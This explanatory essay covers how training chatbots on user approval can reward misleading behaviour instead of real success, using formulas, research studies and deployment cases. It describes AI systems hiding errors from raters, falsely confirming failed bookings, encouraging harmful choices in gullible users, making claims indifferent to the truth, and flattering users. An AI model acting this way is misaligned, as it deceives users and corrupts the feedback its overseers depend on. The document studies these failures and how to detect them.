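The six-step agent in *GAUGE* got high ratings by accident; nobody trained it to seem better than it was. But when a company trains a chatbot on ratings, it makes whatever earned high ratings more common. This can be real success or the appearance of success, and how much of each the training produces depends partly on how often users notice failures.

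### The incentive

Suppose a chatbot succeeds at a share *p* of its tasks and users notice a share *d* of its failures. If users always recognise a success, the only ones who don't believe they got what they wanted are those who noticed a failure. They make up (1 − *p*)*d* of all users, so the share who believe they got what they wanted is:

*B* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*d*

Only noticed failures lower *B*. A chatbot can therefore raise it by failing less often or by failing less noticeably:

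gain in *B* from a small rise in *p* = *d* × the rise

gain in *B* from a small fall in *d* = (1 − *p*) × the fall

If users notice half of the failures, each percentage point of real improvement adds half a point to *B*. If they notice a tenth, it adds a tenth of a point, and if they notice none, it adds nothing. Making failures harder to notice raises *B* most when failures are common.

In the table's invented example, 90% of users who believe they got what they wanted give a thumbs-up, as do 10% of those who notice a failure.

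| Version of the chatbot | Real success (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Believed success (*B*) | Thumbs-ups | Share of thumbs-ups given to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% | 80% | 74% | 27% |
| Succeeds more often | 70% | 50% | 85% | 78% | 19% |
| Fails less noticeably | 60% | 20% | 92% | 83.6% | 35% |
| Succeeds less often, fails even less noticeably | 50% | 10% | 95% | 86% | 48% |

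The last version is the worst but gets the best ratings, and those ratings are weaker evidence of success than the original's. A thumbs-up for the original raises the probability that the task succeeded from 60% to 73%, but a thumbs-up for the last version raises it only from 50% to 52%. So developers can't assume that ratings will be as good evidence after training as they were before. Someone who accepts subjective desire satisfaction could reply that training on ratings led to the right version, since it leaves the most users believing they got what they wanted.

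The example slightly favors hiding failures over real improvement, because it lowers the detection rate by 30 points and raises the success rate by only 10. For the original chatbot, each added point of success raises *B* by 0.5 points, while each point off the detection rate raises it by 0.4. But it matters more which change is easier to make. Getting a deduction right may require the chatbot to learn more tax law, while sounding sure about a wrong one requires only different wording. Real improvement also adds less to *B* as failures become less noticeable. Once the detection rate is 20%, another point of success adds only 0.2 points, while another point off the detection rate still adds 0.4.

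The detection rate can fall even when a chatbot improves. Suppose half of the original chatbot's failures are obvious and the other half are invisible. If training fixes all the obvious ones, the success rate rises to 80%. If training instead makes them invisible, the success rate stays at 60%. The detection rate falls to zero in both cases, and both chatbots get 90% thumbs-ups, so the ratings don't show which one is better.

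Users don't really recognise every success. If they wrongly doubt a share *a* of the successes, the formula becomes:

*B* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The gain from a small rise in *p* is now *d* − *a* times the rise, so ratings reward real improvement only to the extent that users doubt failures more often than successes. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker can detect every error by rejecting everything, unless false alarms are penalized or limited. A user who doubts every result has a detection rate of 100%, but her ratings don't reward improvement at all because she doubts successes as often as failures.

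The formula also gives every failure the same weight. A misspelt street name and a duplicate deduction each count as one failure, though the deduction matters more and is probably harder to spot. Training could remove many small, visible mistakes while adding a few serious, hidden ones. The success rate would then rise even if users were worse off overall.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

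Lang and colleagues analyse the same incentive in their model of a rater who sees only part of what an agent did. Each policy, or way of behaving, has a real average value and an apparent one, and ordinary RLHF learns the apparent one, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explains. The two are related as follows:

apparent value − real value = average overestimation − average underestimation

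Overestimation is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and underestimation is the amount by which it looks worse. In the chatbot example, failures that the user doesn't notice cause overestimation, and successes that the user doubts cause underestimation.

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a better one. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the policy more than the better one, and it appears more valuable. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy less than the better one, but its real value is lower. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets her advisor for an hour a week. She could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour for planning. If she spends the whole hour describing it, her advisor knows more about what she did, but they have no time to discuss what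 she should do next.

Both problems appear in their example of an agent that installs software. The agent has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6, because the rater dislikes having errors concealed. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver installation, exactly as if the agent had stopped there.

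The table applies their formulas to two of the cases they simulated. "Suspicion" is the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

| Chance that CUDA installs | Suspicion | What the agent does | Real value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |
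| 10% | 90% | Stops after the drivers | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Tries CUDA, logs errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Tries CUDA, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, logging errors is best, but hiding them looks better to the rater. The agent is certain to lose 5 points if the log shows an error. If it shows none, the agent loses 6 points multiplied by the rater's suspicion, which comes to 3. Hiding errors therefore scores better unless she is more than about 83% sure that a log like this conceals a failure. More generally, if she deducts an extra *r* points for concealment, the threshold is 5/(5 + *r*), so a larger deduction means that less suspicion is needed to make logging errors score better. When Lang and colleagues varied the penalty and the suspicion in simulations, the trained agent switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where the formula predicted.

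In the second case, the rater is suspicious enough that hiding errors doesn't improve the agent's rating. CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but this rater suspects that a log ending there hides a failure. Training therefore favours attempting the CUDA installation anyway, because she rates a visible failure higher than a short log. This is overjustification, and it shows that making raters more suspicious has its own drawback. A chatbot with very distrustful users might similarly learn to pad correct answers with unnecessary proof.

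### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem compares the policy with the highest apparent value to the policy with the highest real value. If neither is highest on both, the top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one. Its apparent value is higher and its real value is lower, so the gap between them is larger. By the equation above, the gap can be larger only if there is more overestimation or less underestimation.

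*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can rank above a better one only if the error in its favour grows by at least as much as its real value falls. The invented chatbots meet this condition, since the last version succeeds 10 points less often than the original, but the gap between believed and real success grows by 25 points, from 20 to 45.

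The theorem does little more than classify the ways in which training on ratings can go wrong. It doesn't establish how often training goes wrong or how much harm results, and it is uninformative when the top-rated policy is also the best one. Even when the two differ, the gap can be small, as in the first software case, where the top-rated policy is only half a point worse than the best.

Its assumptions are also idealised. There is a single rater with fixed values, the same outcome always produces the same log, and the company has unlimited comparisons and finds the highest-scoring policy, though real training may stop well short of it. The rater also chooses by expected value, with some random error. Lang and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They give a small example in which two different outcomes look the same, so no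 consistent way of choosing would lead training to the best policy.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a misleading policy is a bad one. In one of the paper's examples, raters overestimate the top-rated action, but it is still the best available. In another, they underestimate the top-rated action, yet a different action would have been better. A developer who measured only how much raters overestimate a chatbot therefore couldn't tell whether training had picked the wrong behaviour.

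Lang and colleagues also show that an agent can gain by concealing bad luck, such as a poor starting position. Their model leaves out what happens to users later, as *RLHS* (2025) notes.

### The robot hand

Researchers saw training reward the appearance of success as early as 2017. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's judgments. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. Their choices trained the reward model that scored the agents.

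OpenAI's 2017 announcement *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture from one angle and couldn't easily judge how far the hand was from the ball. The announcement gives this as a single example and doesn't say how often such things happened.

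The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The lines raised the detection rate in the formula, so hovering in front of the ball no longer earned the same approval as holding it. The learning method allowed for people answering at random 10% of the time, but not for a camera angle that misled everybody.

### Why no intent is needed

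Training can produce a hand that appears to trick its raters even if the hand has nothing like a plan and no representation of the camera, the raters or the difference between holding a ball and seeming to hold it. According to OpenAI, its agents began by moving at random. Some of those movements presumably put the hand in line with the ball. Raters preferred the clips in which the hand seemed to have a grip, the reward model learned to score such movements highly, and training made them more frequent.

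*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a method can exploit a flawed scorer without understanding the flaw. It only has to be able to produce behaviour that exploits the flaw, and to favour that behaviour. This applies both to training and to a company that generates several answers and keeps the top-scoring one, or that rewrites a chatbot's instructions until its scores improve.

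Training can also reinforce behaviour that a chatbot already has. A chatbot that helps with tax forms probably already makes some mistakes in a hesitant tone and others in a confident one. If users check the hesitant answers more carefully, they will give more thumbs-downs to hesitant mistakes than to confident ones. Training then shifts the chatbot towards confident mistakes, even if it doesn't detect that they are mistakes.

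Lang and colleagues still call this deception, because their definition requires only "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Other researchers reserve the word for intentional cases. The woman with the duplicate deduction is equally badly off whether or not the system intended to mislead her, but intent matters to a developer, since a system that can predict what its graders will reward might find a new way to mislead them when the old one stops working. Intent may also develop during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a model's willingness to lie depended more on its beliefs about the grader later in training than earlier.

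### When the incentive is harmless

Training on ratings works well when users can see the outcome and the chatbot can't obscure it. The same 2017 project taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, which took a person less than an hour to give. A backflip is hard to define in code, but people can easily recognise one and see when an attempt has failed.

The detection rate has to stay high as the chatbot changes, not just start high, because the formula rewards lowering it even from 100%. A low detection rate does little harm if nothing the chatbot does can lower it further. If users always notice a fifth of the failures, the chatbot can get better ratings from them only by failing less often. Ratings then still reward real success, but weakly, since in the invented example a 10-point rise in real success adds only 1.6 points to the approval rate.

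*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the example of a football referee to illustrate why reliable checking matters. If an infallible video review checks all his decisions after the match and he earns a reward for each correct one, he does best by calling what he believes he saw. If the review makes mistakes that he can predict, he may do better by making calls that exploit them.

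Hiding failures does little to raise the ratings of a chatbot that seldom fails. If it succeeds 98% of the time, hiding every failure could add at most two points to *B*. The incentive is therefore strongest on difficult tasks, where chatbots fail more often. Those are often the tasks that users find hardest to check.

Faking success may also take more effort than it is worth. To fake a program that gives the right output whenever the user tries it, a chatbot more or less has to write a working program. But when the user sees only an explanation, faking is easy, because confident wording takes no more effort than hesitant wording.

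Companies can discourage faking by penalizing it. In the model used by Li and colleagues, misleading the evaluator is no longer worthwhile when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose a change of wording in the invented example cuts the detection rate from 50% to 20%. Each failure is then 24 percentage points more likely to get a thumbs-up. If the company checks a random 5% of answers and deducts points whenever it finds a failure worded this way, the deduction has to be worth about five thumbs-ups to cancel the gain (0.24 ÷ 0.05 = 4.8). It would have to be larger if the company's checkers sometimes missed the failure too.

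## What happened when models were trained on approval

Since 2024, several research teams have trained models on approval and separately measured how well the models did. Meta and OpenAI have also reported the results of training live chatbots partly on users' reactions. In every case, approval rose or at least looked good. The effect on actual success is harder to establish, and one of the best-known laboratory results now looks weaker than it first did.

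### Reading and programming against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its puzzle, an average of 34 tests.

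The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar questions and arguments. The other used a reward model based on ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check code. Because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

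Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, reward from similar questions | Reading, reward from ChatbotArena | Programming |
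|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row shows the evaluators' false-positive rate. Subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate, if an "unsure" verdict counts as noticing the failure. The detection rate fell from 59% to 35% and from 53% to 30% on the two versions of the reading task, and from 70% to 52% on programming.

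The 58.5% in the first column is worse than guessing. The model got only about half of these two-option questions right, so the evaluators must have approved its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

The evaluators worked at least as hard after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the models' answers had changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. They also often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while the original model's usually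 failed the first one.

The short time limits may help explain the errors, since few people can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. The limits were the same before and after training, so they don't explain the increase by themselves, but more careful evaluators might have caught many of the new errors. The study didn't vary the time limit. Most people may spend less than three minutes on a response before pressing a thumbs-up.

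Wen and colleagues also trained versions directly on correctness. These gave more correct answers, and evaluators' approval of them rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards, which suggests that the evaluators' extra errors came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from further training itself.

### The missing stories

The reading result hasn't held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were trying to build on the experiment when they noticed that each model they trained answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, either A or B (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

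The reason seems to lie in the original code, which cut off each story after a few hundred tokens during training. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened texts, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to earn a higher score.

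Chandna and colleagues repeated the ChatbotArena version with the full stories, which they also showed to the reward model. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore seems to be the main reason the original model didn't learn to answer correctly.

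They tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people would have found the repaired model's wrong answers more convincing. In the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut short about 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of their critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. That makes programming the stronger part of the original evidence.

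The original team replies in the forum version that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may have the same problem. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. This is a reasonable way to study raters who can't check, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should lack the story too, since a company would presumably fix a chatbot that couldn't see most of a user's document.

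The human evaluators did have the full passages, so their mistakes about these models were real. The control experiment also suggests the model could learn something about correctness, presumably from the same shortened stories. The critique mainly weakens the inference from this experiment to ordinary RLHF, where a model can often earn approval by getting better at the task. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in live products trained on user feedback.

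### Simulated users and the failed booking

Carroll had earlier worked on an experiment about user feedback. This differs from hired evaluators' feedback because a chatbot often knows something about the user who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated the training on new conversations until the ratings stopped improving.

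In one set of conversations, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. Through training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In other conversations it ignored the error and kept asking for details. Ratings improved even though the bookings still failed.

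A user with a false confirmation is in the same position as the woman with the tax form, at least until the user gets to the airport. This chatbot had no way to make the booking, so, like the reading model with most of its story missing, it could improve its ratings only by changing what people believed. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can discourage a chatbot from admitting failure, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot with a working tool would lie.

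A different problem arose when simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them. After training, the chatbot gave this encouragement. These users got what they wanted, so the harm came from what they wanted.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the users prefer sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers got the same result when they didn't describe these users as gullible, so the chatbot could use other clues to tell the groups apart.

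This behaviour would be hard to notice in an average. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding conversations from safety datasets improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those conversations made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and more often steered users away from making one. That is arguably harder to detect, since a user who gives up on a trip may never know the tool failed.

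How far these results apply to real chatbots depends largely on how realistic the simulated users were. The researchers decided what these users would reward, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real people would respond in similar ways. Some people plausibly do give a thumbs-up to bad advice they wanted to hear. However, researchers can collect as many ratings as they like from simulated users. Real users seldom rate anything, so a real chatbot would have much less feedback from which to learn about a group as small as 2%.

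The 2025 cases involving deployed chatbots support the more general claim that training on users' reactions can make a chatbot more sycophantic. They don't confirm the result about targeting, because neither Meta nor OpenAI reported whether its chatbot treated easily influenced users differently.

### Claims made without regard to the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth to contradict it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

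The models worked as assistants in a simulated shop. A shopper wanted a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but could see only the prices. The researchers gave the assistant information about the cheapest of three products. In a third of the 3,600 cases, this information showed that the product had the feature, in a third it showed that it didn't, and in the rest it didn't show either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature.

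| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant's information supported about 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards. If the assistant had claimed that every product had the feature, the figure would have been 33%. So after training, a shopper learned very little from being told that a product had the feature. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

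The objection about missing stories doesn't apply to the bottom row, because the assistant had the information and contradicted it. It could also have been honest and suggested one of the other products, though a shopper might have been less pleased to hear that the cheapest one wouldn't do.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether training had confused the model about the facts or made it less likely to report them. They asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement as its degree of belief. They then calculated a score:

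Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index score close to 1 means that a model's claims have almost nothing to do with its beliefs. A model that says what it believes scores close to 0, as does a consistent liar, because its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse. Training raised the index by 0.285, which the researchers take to mean that the model's beliefs stayed much the same but it became less committed to reporting them.

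This interpretation assumes that answers to multiple-choice questions reveal what a model believes, which is open to dispute. The index would also rise if the model had learned to say yes to nearly everything. That habit would be just as bad for the shopper, but it is much cruder than learning when a false claim will work.

The study also looked at subtler ways to mislead, including paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. For example, a seller might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A company that checked only whether each sentence was true would miss this. Paltering lowered a measure of how well shoppers' decisions served them by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, when it was also much more common. Unverified claims did about as much harm as before, while vague wording no longer had a measurable effect.

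An AI model labelled replies for paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. Human labellers barely agreed with each other on these labels, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the AI model matched their majority label 70% to 90% of the time. The results about product features are less affected by this problem, because it is easier to tell whether a reply claims that a television has 8K resolution.

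The shop was also a setting where the truth would often disappoint people. Across a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language increased by only about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. Training on approval isn't the only cause of misleading language. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's, its unverified claims increased by 26% without any further training.

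### Hearts in a live chatbot

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. People who use its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three were trained with the same reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had been trained on data from hired annotators, but the weight given to predicted hearts differed for each version. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

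| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Predicted helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute the extra hearts to the change in training. The 28% increase is large in relative terms but amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

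People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this association and, as a side effect, the chatbot began to end conversations that weren't over. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

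Adding "bye" to more replies can raise the number of hearts without making the replies better, but it probably explains only a small part of the increase. The version with the highest weight on hearts included "bye" in about two more replies per hundred. If each of those replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest presumably came from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone.

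The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth may be much of what people want. Hearts are a worse guide to factual accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so training with it would have done little to make the chatbot more accurate about, for example, a tax form.

The helpfulness scores came from a model that predicts what annotators prefer, so the experiment mostly compares two kinds of approval, and the lower scores don't show that users got less of what they wanted. The researchers also say that giving more weight to hearts leaves less of the training effort for helpfulness, and they found that the two scores generally rose together. The drop may therefore reflect a limited amount of training more than a conflict between pleasing users and helping them.

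Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The association was modest, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return. The researchers warn against using predicted hearts alone, because the prediction mainly reflects positive tone.

### The GPT-4o update

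In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off and were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

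OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then relied partly on ratings of the same kind, along with users' preferences, in the live test to decide whether the new version was better. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, that tendency affects both the training and the test. The expert testers were useful because they used a different standard, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

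OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It is less clear how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, among other things. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the problem. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. Its accounts don't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, and give no figures for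 approval or for how well the model helped people.

OpenAI still considers user feedback useful, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But after the rollback, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It also said it would consider blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the live tests looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret an answer they liked, but not when they never find out that the answer was wrong.

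Flattery is also easier to notice than an incorrect tax form. A user who gets extravagant praise for an ordinary idea can see from the reply itself that something is odd, and can compare it with the replies other people got. If the update had instead made the model slightly better at hiding its mistakes, two days of user feedback might not have revealed the problem.

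## Whether users find out later and correct the signal

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, partly because of user feedback. The episode suggests a reply to the worry about ratings. If people who learn that a chatbot misled them rate it lower next time, or stop using it, a company can't profit from false impressions for long. This works only if people find out they were misled, connect it to the chatbot, and respond in a way the company records.

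### Learning at once, later or never

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, trace this classification to Phillip Nelson in 1970. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before they pay. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

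A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but often not whether the mechanic needed to replace the part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, write that a customer who has paid may still worry that nobody did the work or that she didn't need it. Both problems can arise with a chatbot. It may claim to have checked a tax form against this year's rules when it hasn't, or it may tell a programmer to rewrite a whole module when changing one line would have fixed the bug, leaving her pleased because the program works.

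| When the user learns of the failure | Example | What could correct the signal |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A programmer runs the chatbot's code and it crashes | Her first rating |
| Later | A chatbot says it has booked a flight, and the traveller learns at the airport that it hasn't | A second rating, a complaint or her departure |
| Never | A chatbot writes a weak cover letter, and the applicant never learns that a better one would have got him an interview | Nothing he does |

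The applicant knows that he didn't get an interview, but like the developers in METR's trial, he can't compare the result with what would have happened otherwise. Which category a case falls into also depends on the user. An accountant would spot the duplicate deduction at once, but the woman who filed the form will learn of it only if the tax office writes to her in a year or two.

People change their verdicts when someone later shows them the outcome, as the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* did. Outside a study, a correction reaches the company only if users discover the failure, blame the chatbot, and then complain or leave. Suppose users notice 20% of a chatbot's failures immediately and another 40% later. Half of those who find out later blame the chatbot rather than the airline or themselves, and a fifth of those who blame it complain or leave. Only 4% of all failures then lead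 to a late correction (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2), which raises the share of failures that register with the company from 20% to 24%.

These numbers are invented, but even a small share of later corrections could make hiding failures a net loss for the company if each one does enough harm. In the example, 4 of every 80 failures that users miss at first, or one in twenty, end in a complaint or a departure. If hiding a failure wins one extra thumbs-up, the company loses overall once a complaint or departure hurts it more than 20 thumbs-ups help it. Losing a regular customer may well hurt that much.

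But the company would have to include users' departures in its training data, and a departure doesn't show which of a hundred answers caused it. Training would also still favour failures that nobody ever discovers over those discovered later, because undiscovered failures can't be penalised.

### Claude users who acted on its advice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has some evidence on how ratings change after people act. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come to believe something false, adopt value judgments that aren't really her own, or act against her own values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's relatives are spying on her, tell her that her partner is toxic and she must leave, or write a message to an ex that she sends word for word.

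Anthropic reports that in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, severe cases occurred about once in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, once in 2,100 for value judgments and once in 6,000 for actions. To study approval, the researchers used a different sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in the labelled conversations with the share in the whole sample.

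| What was at risk | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the user had adopted the belief or judgment, or had acted |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | More thumbs-ups than average | More thumbs-ups than average |
| Value judgments | More than average | Fewer than average |
| Actions | More than average | Fewer than average |

The bottom row fits the reply that disappointed users correct the signal. Some people who sent partners, relatives or exes messages that Claude had drafted came back to say things like "I should have listened to my own intuition", and their ratings were well below average.

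However, part of this result comes from how the researchers found these cases. Sharma and colleagues point out that the signs they looked for often included expressions of regret, so they were partly selecting people who had already said they were unhappy. Users who sent the message and regretted it a week later, without returning to the conversation, would have left any earlier thumbs-up in place. The figures therefore can't show what share of people who act on bad advice later correct their rating. The row on value judgments deserves extra caution because the researchers found no such cases in the sample of 1.5 million.

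The top row is a bigger problem for the reply. Some users adopted elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Some lost money or became isolated. Most of these users kept believing the theories, and conversations like theirs got more thumbs-ups than average. Selection also affects this result, because one sign of an adopted belief was a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which an approving user is more likely to make.

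Even so, these cases show that a person can suffer the consequences of an error without discovering it. A traveller with no ticket will almost certainly realise what went wrong, but someone who believes his colleagues are plotting against him may take their anger at his accusations as further proof, when it ought to make him doubt the plot. If he asked Claude whether the plot was real because he wanted to know, he has believed fulfilment without desire fulfilment.

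The comparison between rated conversations also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. The researchers found the pattern in every subject area they checked, so topic doesn't seem to explain it.

They also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering replies, and so train a chatbot to give them. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 candidate conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each of these prompts 32 times, and the researchers selected the answers that scored highest with a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly by score barely changed the share of disempowering answers. So this reward model didn't favor such answers, as users' thumbs-ups suggest users do, but it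 didn't penalize them much either. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the AI model that graded the answers was inconsistent.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An experiment can provide the comparison missing from the Claude data. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. They first measured how often 11 models explicitly approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so "49% more often than humans".

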